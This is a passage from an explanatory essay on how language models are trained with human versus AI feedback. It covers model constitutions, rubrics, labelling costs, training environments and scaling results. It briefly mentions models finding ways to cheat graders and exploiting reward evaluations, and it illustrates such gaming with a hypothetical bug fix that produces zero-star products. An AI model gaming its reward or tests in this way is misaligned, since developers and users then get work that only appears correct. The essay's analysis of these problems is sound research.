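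Hilton's reason for optimism has a weak point, because fear of disaster motivates a developer to spend on safety but not necessarily on human feedback. A company that believed an AI judge would catch the same faults as people could reasonably spend its 1% on something else. So the argument that developers can afford human feedback also needs a reason to think that people add something worth paying for.

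Lambert makes a commercial argument for human feedback. He writes that AI feedback "will never fully replace human data, even for evaluation", and reports that people in the industry often see human data as a major advantage over competitors. He cites research in which sending difficult cases to people and most of the rest to AI gave the best results across a broad set of tests. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback, and expects that they will probably add human feedback as their operations grow. The argument from competition predicts nearly the reverse, that developers will start with people and then drop them to save money.

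This evidence does not support "never", however. Lambert himself says that no study has focused on the right balance between human and AI feedback across broader domains, and that nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control over finished products. Much of his case rests on what companies do in private, and they have not published evidence that they are right.

### People write the principles and machines apply them

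A developer that sends its hard cases to people still uses human judgement of outputs. On the upstream view, people can judge few outputs and human judgement will still keep its place, provided people write the standard that the automated judge applies.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it treats as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to produce data that can train later versions, including conversations where the constitution might matter, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's 40 contractors did the ranking for InstructGPT. The announcement is good evidence that Claude now does some of this work for Anthropic, but poor evidence of how much, because it gives no figure for the share of rankings Claude produces.

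The constitution is also much longer than a page of principles. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 26,000 English words. He recounts that a user had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The text had evidently influenced the model. But a model can recite a document without following it, and Anthropic warns readers of the gap between its intentions and what Claude does.

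OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that dozens of employees have written parts of it, and that the company trains its models towards it and evaluates them against it. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for human readers and deliberately left out the details of training. The Spec is therefore a clear example of people setting the target, though it is less clear whether machines do the judging.

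OpenAI also gives a reason why people would keep this role even if models became far more capable. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-off to make when people disagree about values. For example, OpenAI wants its model to help a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A very intelligent judge could have preferred either response, so somebody had to choose between them, and would still have to even if judging were free and the judge made no mistakes.

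That argument supports a human role in choosing standards more than in writing them out in detail. Models already write most rubrics. In one set-up that Lambert describes, the developer gives a model a science question and a reference answer, and tells it to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria. People write only the instructions. If a developer did this for 12,500 requests, with ten criteria each, and trained on eight answers to each request, a judge would issue a million marks, all of which trace back to about a page of human writing.

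Experts spending half an hour on each of those rubrics would need 6,250 hours, and twice that for twice as many requests. When human work grows with the number of requests, developers have the same reason to automate it to save money as they do with rating answers. A constitution takes the same work to write whether the developer trains on a thousand answers or a billion, so developers have little to gain from automating it. Upstream human judgement should therefore be safest in the general documents and least safe in the rubrics. Even the general documents are no longer purely human work, since Anthropic asked earlier Claude models, as well as outside experts, for comments on its constitution.

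### Is one page applied a million times still human feedback?

If human feedback means people's judgements of a model's own outputs, the million marks aren't human feedback, because no person looked at the outputs. The marks still reflect the intent of the people who wrote the page, because if they had written a different one, the judge would have rewarded different answers and the finished model would behave differently. Whether that counts as human judgement keeping its place depends on which measure of displacement one uses.

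| Measure | If only judgements of outputs count | If the page counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 of 1 million | Still 0, because a page is not a label |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | None | All of it, because the reward applies what people wrote |
| Spending on reward signals | None | The authors' pay, beside the cost of running the judge |
| Influence | None | However much the model's behaviour changes when the authors change the page |

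In this example, it can be true of the same model both that machines have displaced people, measured by the number of labels, and that people are still in charge, measured by influence. The second claim uses a broader sense of influence that includes what people wrote as well as what they judged.

The retraining test described earlier works here too. A developer could reverse one principle on the page, retrain the model and count the answers that change. If hardly any change, the page has little influence. But a large change wouldn't prove that its authors are in control, because an influential page can still produce answers they would dislike, and somebody has to read the answers to find out whether it does.

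Losing a person's reaction to the actual output matters because Christiano and colleagues turned to human feedback for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Writing principles takes more than recognition, since people have to describe good behaviour before they have seen what the model will do. Suppose the developer in the online shop example asks the shop's manager for principles about bug fixes. She might well ask for a fix that works, an honest explanation and no unnecessary length. She probably wouldn't think to forbid making new products look like the worst ones in the shop, but she would object as soon as she saw a page full of zero-star products.

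The 2017 experiment included a small test of one goal expressed both as a formula and as an instruction to human raters. The reward formula for a simulated robot called Ant included a bonus for staying upright, and the researchers also told raters to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Ant learned significantly better from the human comparisons than from comparisons that a program generated using the formula. Human feedback also did better in the driving game Enduro. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the game's own score. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the score.

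These results count against crude formulas more than against principles in plain language. An AI judge that could watch the clips and understand the words "standing upright" might have reacted much as the contractors did. So the dispute is about how well a judge can fill in what written principles leave out. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to settle the messy ones. It doubts that everything important about a model's behaviour will ever reduce to explicit rules. Anthropic similarly warns that rules can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. In its new constitution, it relies less on rules and more on explaining the reasons behind them, hoping that Claude will apply those reasons sensibly to new cases.

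A broader instruction probably helps with unforeseen cases, but it also leaves more of the decision to the machine. A judge told to check whether an answer names the true cause of a bug has little room for interpretation. Telling it to reward what a thoughtful programmer would do might catch the zero stars, but the result then depends on the judge's idea of a thoughtful programmer, most of which comes from outside the written instruction. OpenAI objects to reducing the whole Spec to "be helpful and safe" for a related reason, which is that people would then have no way to debate where the boundaries should lie.

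An AI judge that misreads a principle can also introduce bias, in the sense described earlier, by making the same mistake wherever that principle applies across all million marks, whereas a contractor who misunderstands the instructions spoils only their own ratings.

### Letting people react to the results

The people who write a model's guidelines can still look at its outputs and revise the guidelines. OpenAI changes its Model Spec in response to public complaints and to patterns that staff notice during testing. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes OpenAI's test suite for the Model Spec, says that the document evolves as the company collects feedback and finds new cases that need a rule. A person's reaction to an output can therefore reach the model through a revised text, though later than a rating would.

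Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced bizarre results. In Pong, the agent could learn to avoid losing points without learning to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people have to give feedback while the agent is learning. A language model with a constitution can judge a much wider range of behaviour than a reward model fitted to early clips, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way. But in both cases, people have finished their work before any strange behaviour appears.

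Some researchers are trying to build the reaction back into rubric-based training. In *APTER* (2026), experts write the initial criteria, then inspect samples of requests, answers and rubrics and study the cases where they disagree with the AI judge. They work out whether the model gave a bad answer, the judge misapplied the rubric, the rubric itself was flawed, or the underlying criteria were. If a judge gives the zero-star fix full marks because no criterion mentions side effects, a more accurate judge would do the same, so the experts have to change the criteria. They do this between training runs, since the criteria stay fixed within each run.

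Experts may not need to write the new criteria themselves. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that learns reusable rubrics from people's margin comments on documents. These rubrics helped predict people's comments better than using no rubric or looking up earlier examples, and they helped language models revise documents. With such a system, a manager who wrote "this looks terrible" beside the zero stars would have supplied a criterion without thinking of it in advance. The researchers say they still need to check further how well their automatic evaluation agrees with human judgement in this setting, so it remains unclear how faithfully the rubrics capture what the commenters meant.

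A modest number of human reactions could be enough to catch common faults. If one answer in 1,000 has a certain fault, a person who reads 3,000 answers at random has a 95% chance of coming across it. Those readings would equal only 0.3% of the million marks, yet a single objection could change the page behind all of them. A fault that affects one answer in 100,000 would take about 300,000 readings to find with the same confidence, so cost becomes a problem again. Both figures hold only if the reader can recognise the fault on sight. The shop's manager would recognise the problem with the zero stars, but nobody could do so with the argument for the particle accelerator.

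## What human feedback costs beside the alternatives

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of an AI judge's label at less than a cent. Checking 300,000 answers for a rare fault would therefore cost about $300,000 or more with human readers and under $3,000 with an AI judge. How much this gap matters depends on how many judgements a model needs and what the rest of its training costs.

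### The price of one judgement

Lambert's AI price is for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and other AI judges can cost much more or much less. In the medical grading experiment described earlier, the price per task ranged from about 0.05 cents with Gemma to 13 cents with Claude Opus. Even a human rater paid one dollar per task would cost only about eight times as much as Claude Opus.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of the two methods, estimated that a label cost 6 cents from an AI judge and 67 cents from a person. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's prices at the time, which were 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens written. A request to compare two summaries took 830 tokens on average, and the judge's reasoning took 61. Each comparison was run twice, with the summaries in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. The human estimate applies Google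 Cloud's charge of about 11 cents per 50 words to 304 words of reading. The estimates leave out training the raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI judge. The AI label was about 12 times cheaper in 2023, compared with at least 100 times on Lambert's figures for 2026. Lambert explains that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while AI judges get better and cheaper.

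The cost of specialists is harder to estimate. Kandpal and Raffel, in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), cite annotation pay of $1 to $50 an hour from a 2023 source. That range is too wide and too old for estimating what a doctor or an engineer charges now. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume that each high-quality human-labeled training example costs $100, but this is a guess at the cost of expert work, not a quoted price.

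Running a program costs only the processor time. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, a test suite that takes a minute costs less than a tenth of a cent to run. For a check as simple as whether an answer is all in lowercase, Lambert calls the label "free" in *Lecture 8* of his course.

| What the developer buys | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison by a human rater | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 | Lambert, for 2026 |
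| An hour of annotation | $1 to $50 | A 2023 range cited by Kandpal and Raffel |
| A training example labelled to a high standard | $100 | Assumed by Zhu and Kang |
| A label from an AI judge | Under 1 cent | Lambert, for 2026 |
| A one-minute run of a test suite | Under a tenth of a cent | Illustration, at 5 cents per processor-hour |

### Ten million answers: an illustration

Suppose a developer's model will produce ten million answers during reinforcement learning, and each needs a reward. Human judgements cost $1 each and AI judgements cost 1 cent. Assume that running a reward model costs a twentieth of a cent per answer, the same as the Gemma judge. This is probably an overestimate, because a reward model only has to produce one number.

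Having people judge all ten million answers costs $10 million. At three minutes per answer, the work takes 500,000 hours, so a thousand raters working 40-hour weeks would need twelve and a half weeks. Alternatively, people could make 100,000 comparisons for $100,000, and the developer could fit a reward model to them. Scoring all the answers with that model costs another $5,000. If an AI judge makes the 100,000 comparisons instead, they cost $1,000.

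For comparison, the reinforcement-learning run for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing, according to Zhu and Kang. The last column uses a hypothetical run costing $100 million.

| Source of the rewards | Cost | Compared with a $500,000 run | Compared with a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge all ten million answers | $10,000,000 | 2,000% | 10% |
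| People make 100,000 comparisons for a reward model | $105,000 | 21% | 0.1% |
| An AI judge makes 100,000 comparisons for a reward model | $6,000 | 1.2% | 0.006% |
| An AI judge scores all ten million answers | $100,000 | 20% | 0.1% |

The reward model saves so much because the human part of the bill no longer depends on the length of training. With N answers, C comparisons, a price h for each human judgement and a price s for each score from the reward model, the two bills are

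people judge everything: N × h

people train a reward model: C × h + N × s

Doubling the number of answers adds $10 million to the first bill and $5,000 to the second, because in the second case the developer pays for human feedback once per model instead of once per answer. This approach assumes, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, that the reward model's errors should shrink faster than the policy's as labels accumulate, because predicting a preference is usually easier than writing a good answer.

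In this example, using people to train a reward model costs about the same as having an AI judge score every answer. Replacing the human comparisons with the AI judge's saves $99,000 on either run, which is a fifth of the cost of the small run and 0.1% of the cost of the large one. Small developers therefore face far more pressure to switch. That fits Lambert's remark that AI feedback let people run RLHF experiments they couldn't previously afford.

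Human feedback is a less trivial expense when the comparisons are difficult or go out of date. At $10 each, 100,000 comparisons cost $1 million, or 1% of the large run. Developers need fresh comparisons as the policy changes, so they pay for each round of collection. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert. Fourteen rounds at that size and price would cost $14 million, which is 14% of the large run and more than Christiano's 10% gap. A single round at $100 per comparison would cost $10 million, as much as having ordinary raters judge all ten million answers.

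### What InstructGPT cost and what it bought

InstructGPT, from 2022, is still the best-documented case of a company paying for human feedback on a language model. About 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,207 prompts to train OpenAI's reward model, and to another 17,887 to check it. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, so the training set held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they treated each pair as a separate example.

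They don't report the labour bill. At $10 per ranking, all 51,094 would cost about $511,000 today. They do report the computing, in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second):

| Stage, for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 |

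The two later stages together used 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. For DeepSeek's R1, reinforcement learning alone used about 5% as much, based on the figures given earlier.

For that money, OpenAI got the small InstructGPT model that beat a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent.

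This is good evidence that human feedback was worth buying in 2022, but weaker evidence about whether it is worth buying now, because the alternative then was a model with no training in following instructions. InstructGPT had also learned from about 13,000 requests with model answers, most of them written by contractors, so not all of the improvement came from the comparisons. A developer today would want to know how much better InstructGPT was than the same model trained by a good AI judge, but no such judge existed in 2022.

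### Waiting, recruiting and disagreement

Buying human comparisons also takes time. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a small contract of about $500,000 that runs for six weeks, with the vendor delivering comparisons weekly. The developer spends the first weeks on calibration and expects to discard more of the early data because of its quality. If all goes well, the model is visibly better by week four or five. If $500,000 buys 50,000 comparisons at $10 each and the developer discards a third of them, the rest cost $15 each.

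Cursor could release about 200 retrained models in those six weeks, at a rate of one every five hours. Mercor's *What is RLAIF in AI alignment, and how does it work?* estimates that an AI judge labels a pair of answers in seconds, while a person can take minutes, not counting scheduling, onboarding and quality control. Mercor sells human data, so it has little reason to exaggerate the advantage of AI judges.

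The delay is worse because comparisons go out of date. A developer running late can't easily reschedule the labelling, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and the developer has to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks in advance. If its model isn't ready, the developer may have to pay for comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a finished model.

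Access to good raters is uneven too. Lambert writes that vendors have a limited supply of people and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people who build or buy training tasks. One founder told them that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to do the work. Both accounts can be true, since a vendor can have plenty of applicants but few whose work a developer would trust.

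Reliable labels cost more when raters disagree. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, "for cost reasons". Their contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made independent mistakes, each rater would be right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price. But some disagreement is about taste, and in those cases extra raters only show how divided people are.

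### What it costs to write an automatic reward

A test suite may be almost free to run, but somebody has to build the task it tests. In reinforcement learning for agents, a task is an instruction and a grader, set in an environment where the model can act, such as a code repository or an imitation website. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and that of a rare complex one at $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that imitation websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack.

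Much of the expense is human work. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a grader needs many rounds of revision before models stop finding ways to cheat it. The task also has to be hard enough to teach something but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of attempts. If no attempt succeeds, another person may have to solve the task without help to show that it can be done.

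An automatic reward for a long programming task can cost far more per attempt than a reward derived from people's comparisons of short answers. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run and that the developer uses the task five times. Spread over those 320 attempts, a task costing $200 to $2,000 adds between 63 cents and $6.25 to each. The reward model in the illustration cost about a cent per answer, including the human comparisons used to train it. The automatic reward still costs much less than paying a programmer to review every attempt, and the task's price covers the exercise as well as the grader.

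Environments also keep their value for longer than comparisons do. SemiAnalysis describes the imitation websites as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. Tasks do become too easy as models improve, though. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of its attempts.

Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should spend more on each task, because a bad one wastes the computing used to train on it. They expected attempts to grow to 500,000 tokens and priced the computing at $15 per million tokens, what customers then paid to use Grok 4:

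500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per run

Five runs bring the total to $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense. Staff at Mechanize, which sells such tasks, predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their $2,400 estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the length they were already seeing, five runs cost $480, or $160 if the developer's own computing costs a third of what customers pay. Barber and Denain reported prices mostly below the prediction, but high enough to show that developers pay people a good deal for supposedly automatic rewards.

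### Whether human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang estimate that human data now costs more than computing. They added up the 2024 revenues of major labelling companies and compared the total with the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

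Zhu and Kang also compared data and computing costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning. At $100 each, these would cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which they value at $60,000. They point out that if the true price per example were a tenth of their estimate, the data would still cost about 3 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

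The MiniMax figure holds only if people labelled the examples, however, and Zhu and Kang did not know what the company paid. If each example cost $3.57, the data would cost as much as the computing. A developer who collected existing problems with known answers, or had another model produce the labels, could easily pay less than that. The industry-wide comparison has a different weakness, because it sets the labelling companies' revenue from all their customers against the computing cost of a handful of finished models.

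Zhu and Kang also leave out the computing used for research before the final run and the cost of building data centres. Barber and Denain include research and reach the opposite conclusion about training environments, expecting spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Anthropic's figure is about 5% of OpenAI's, though Anthropic is a smaller company.

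Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts as computing. A hypothetical developer spends $100 million on a final training run, $900 million on the experiments leading up to it and $300 million on human data. The data costs three times as much as the final run but 30% as much as all the computing. The second comparison is more useful to a developer deciding whether it can afford human data, because it also has to pay for the experiments.

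Kandpal and Raffel estimate what pretraining text would cost if developers paid people to write it. They price the training data of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, assuming that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion, and the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They argue that the writers deserve payment, which most never received. But they don't show that developers have to pay these amounts, and Shah expected competitive methods to rely on free text.

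In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue expects free data to run short. He forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, with laboratories investing as much in data as in computing. His total includes tasks made by experts and licences for private archives.

All of these estimates combine spending on people's judgements of a model's outputs with spending on other human work. Labelling companies sell comparisons of outputs, but also written answers, problems with known solutions and, increasingly, whole training environments. If most of the hypothetical developer's $300 million went to programmers writing tasks and tests, its spending on people could keep growing while it bought fewer human judgements every year.

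## Whether larger models need less human feedback

The costs in the previous section all depend on how many judgements a developer has to buy. If larger models learn more from each judgement, human feedback could get cheaper as AI improves, even though raters' pay doesn't fall. Jacob Hilton gives reasons both to expect and to doubt this in his essay on alignment data.

Larger models generally learn more from each example, especially after pretraining, so the amount of feedback needed for any given task should fall over time. Developers may need carefully checked data only for the last few rounds of fine-tuning. Models might also do most of the reasoning about whether an output is good for people, leaving people little to add. In the extreme case, a model would learn everything about how people evaluate its work from unlabelled data, and would need only a very small amount of feedback to adopt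 that evaluation as its objective. Hilton points out that the instruction "be intent aligned", meaning roughly "try to do what people want", contains very little information once a model understands exactly what it means.

Larger models may still need a lot of human feedback, because reinforcement learning gets little information from each reward. Models trained from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well. Methods in which models supervise themselves may fail or be unstable. A model that can predict exactly how people evaluate it may also exploit the evaluation more easily, so developers may prefer methods that use more human data. People will also give smarter models harder and more specialised work, so the models may need more guidance on how to do it.

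Hilton leaned towards thinking that little data would be needed in the end. He thought that experiments could reveal a lot about the short-term trend, but warned against extrapolating too far from them.

### Why size can't replace data completely

One of Hilton's reasons for doubt comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. A common one is

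loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures how badly the model predicts, N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of data. E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experimental results. A larger model shrinks only the term with N, and more data shrinks only the term with D.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters learns from 100,000 examples. E is 1, the size term is 0.3 and the data term is 0.2, so the loss is 1.5. Suppose too that ten times the parameters halves the size term and ten times the data halves the data term. These are the numbers of examples the developer would need to bring the loss down to 1.3:

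| Parameters | Size term | Data term must be at most | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 260,000 |
| 100 billion | 0.075 | 0.225 | 68,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0375 | 0.2625 | 41,000 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.3 | 26,000 |

Larger models need less data here, but the reduction shrinks as models grow. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters reduces the requirement by 192,000 examples, while going from 1 trillion to infinity reduces it by only 15,000. To reach a loss of L, a model of any size needs at least (B / (L − E))^(1/b) examples. Lowering the target loss from 1.3 to 1.1 would raise this minimum from 26,000 examples to a million.

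Hilton notes that these formulas describe models trained from scratch, whereas developers collect human feedback for models that are already pretrained. He still expects models to need some minimum amount of feedback, because feedback has to carry information. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so identifying one of 1,024 equally likely sets of preferences takes at least ten choices. If raters are right 84% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's contractors, each choice gives only about 0.37 bits and the minimum rises to 28. Both numbers are small, so this limit matters only if pretraining leaves a great many possibilities open.

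### How much data a tenfold larger model replaces

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining saves. They pretrained models of many sizes on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on different amounts of Python code. For each one, they calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do as well without pretraining, and called this the effective data transferred. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was about a thousand times the amount of Python used in fine-tuning.

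When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

A model ten times larger multiplies the result by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. To get the same increase by adding Python data, a developer would need 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 129, times as much. Hernandez and colleagues describe this as approximately a hundredfold increase because 0.38 is about twice 0.18.

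This apparent saving on human feedback is large partly because extra Python helped so little. A hundred times as much Python multiplied the effective data transferred by only 2.3. When the researchers replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, the exponent for parameters stayed at 0.38 but the exponent for fine-tuning data fell to 0.096. The same calculation then gives a saving of about 9,000-fold, even though larger models had become no better at using what they learned in pretraining.

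With a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they got larger, as the first formula predicts. The pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly than before, so pretraining had pushed the floor beyond the range of the experiment. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula in which there can still be a floor:

loss = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

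Here p is the amount of pretraining data and f the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the term containing p towards zero but doesn't affect G. If G is above zero, a developer with unlimited pretraining data still needs fine-tuning data to get the loss close to E. For example, if β is 0.5 and pretraining can shrink the part in brackets by at most a factor of ten, pretraining can replace at most 99% of the fine-tuning data.

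None of this involved human feedback. Hernandez and colleagues tested only text prediction on Python code, and said it was unclear how well their findings would apply to reinforcement learning. But they suggested a cheap test for developers deciding whether to buy more of an expensive kind of data, such as people's preferences between summaries. The developer fine-tunes a model on 1% and 10% of its existing data, then fine-tunes models of different sizes on all of it, and compares the gains from more data with those from larger models.

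In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, part of an OpenAI project that led up to InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the number of comparisons made a reward model about 1.1 percentage points better at predicting people's choices, and doubling its size added about 1.8 points. At those rates, making the model ten times larger would add about 6 points, and getting the same gain from more comparisons would take about 43 times as many.

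The larger reward models also did better on summaries of news articles, a task for which they had no labels. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the raters 62.4% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

That also shows why the trend can't continue for long, since the larger model had nearly reached the limit set by the raters' own disagreements. A reward model can be that accurate and still be wrong in ways that matter. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model had a stronger bias toward length than people did.

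### A rough check with newer models

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, allows a rough check of these ratios. The team fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. If a model ten times larger needed only a hundredth of the labels, the large model with 7,000 comparisons should do about as well as the small one with 800,000. The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the better answer.

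| Test | 7 billion parameters, 7,000 comparisons | 72 billion parameters, 7,000 comparisons | 7 billion parameters, 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences between chatbots | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Questions of knowledge | 63.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| Mathematics | 71.0 | 69.9 | 79.0 |
| Well-written answers with faults | 78.9 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

The larger model more than made up for the missing comparisons on questions of knowledge and nearly made up for them in spotting faulty answers. It made up only half the difference on users' preferences, and on mathematics it was slightly worse than the small model with the same data. The datasets differ in their requests and in who labelled them, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. But they do suggest that the number of labels a larger model can replace depends on the task. A large model brings a lot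 of knowledge from pretraining, which helps most when judging answers mainly requires knowledge.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied a different way to save labels. They trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to predict which answer in each pair had more net votes from users. They then fine-tuned these models on the smaller preference datasets. With 7,000 comparisons, training on the forum votes first raised the large model's score on users' preferences between chatbots from 64.8 to 66.7. This closed more than half the gap to the 68.1 it scored with 800,000 comparisons and no votes.

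The votes helped less when there were more comparisons to learn from. On one programming test, they raised the large model's score from 60.8 to 69.3 with 7,000 comparisons, but only from 72.2 to 73.5 with 800,000. The votes replaced some human feedback, but they don't count as human feedback in the sense used here because forum users were judging answers other people had written.

### When more data doesn't help

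Larger models and more forum votes improved some kinds of judgement much more than others. Wang and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters before any fine-tuning. Models of every size kept improving with more votes at judging answers with deliberate faults. On questions with known answers, the largest model improved on every test, the middle one on only a few, and the smallest on none. None of the models kept improving on subjective preferences.

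Part of the reason is style. At the start of training, a model picked the more popular answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more votes, the model relied less on length, but many of the judges in the subjective tests still liked long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on most of the subjective tests, so size helped somewhat. More votes still didn't help, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

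Disagreement between people could explain some of it. Suppose 60% of users prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a brief one, and nothing in the request shows which kind of user is asking. The best possible reward model, whatever its size, would always pick the detailed answer and be right 60% of the time. To improve on that, the developer would have to collect different information, such as who is asking and what they want the answer for.

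Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, are often cited for the discouraging finding that RLHF doesn't improve much with scale. Working at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, they trained more than 20 models with between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained a policy on more than 200,000 requests. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off. (Overoptimisation, covered in "What happens when a weak signal is optimised hard", is a worse version of this, in which true quality falls.)

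A fixed reward model, rather than people, scored the answers in that experiment, so the result shows that a developer gains little more by using the same reward model on more requests. It is weak evidence about the value of more human judgements. When Hou and colleagues gave a reward model more training data, it got better at choosing between answers. They tested this only in mathematics, on 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled right or wrong. For the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions.

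They also found that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The larger policy may have had less room to improve. But the reward model was much smaller than that policy and may have been too weak to improve it much. If so, larger models need better feedback, which usually costs more. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. On a test of general preferences, training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model gave better results than with the 32-billion one. The researchers suspected that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the human data.

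Adding more requests can also harm a model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training method that selects which requests to use. Increasing the share of newly collected requests from 10% to 20% or 50% made the model noticeably worse. The researchers took this as a sign that good requests are scarce. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore consider what it asks people to judge as well as how often.

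### Choosing which answers people compare

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a much larger saving than earlier researchers had found by choosing comparisons carefully. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put the earlier gains at two to five times, on a narrower range of requests. Christiano and colleagues had tried an early version of the idea in 2017, with the mixed results described earlier. The new algorithm combines it with constant updating, so that people always judge answers from the latest policy. It works in batches of 64 requests:

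1. The policy writes 16 answers to each request, which makes 120 possible pairs.
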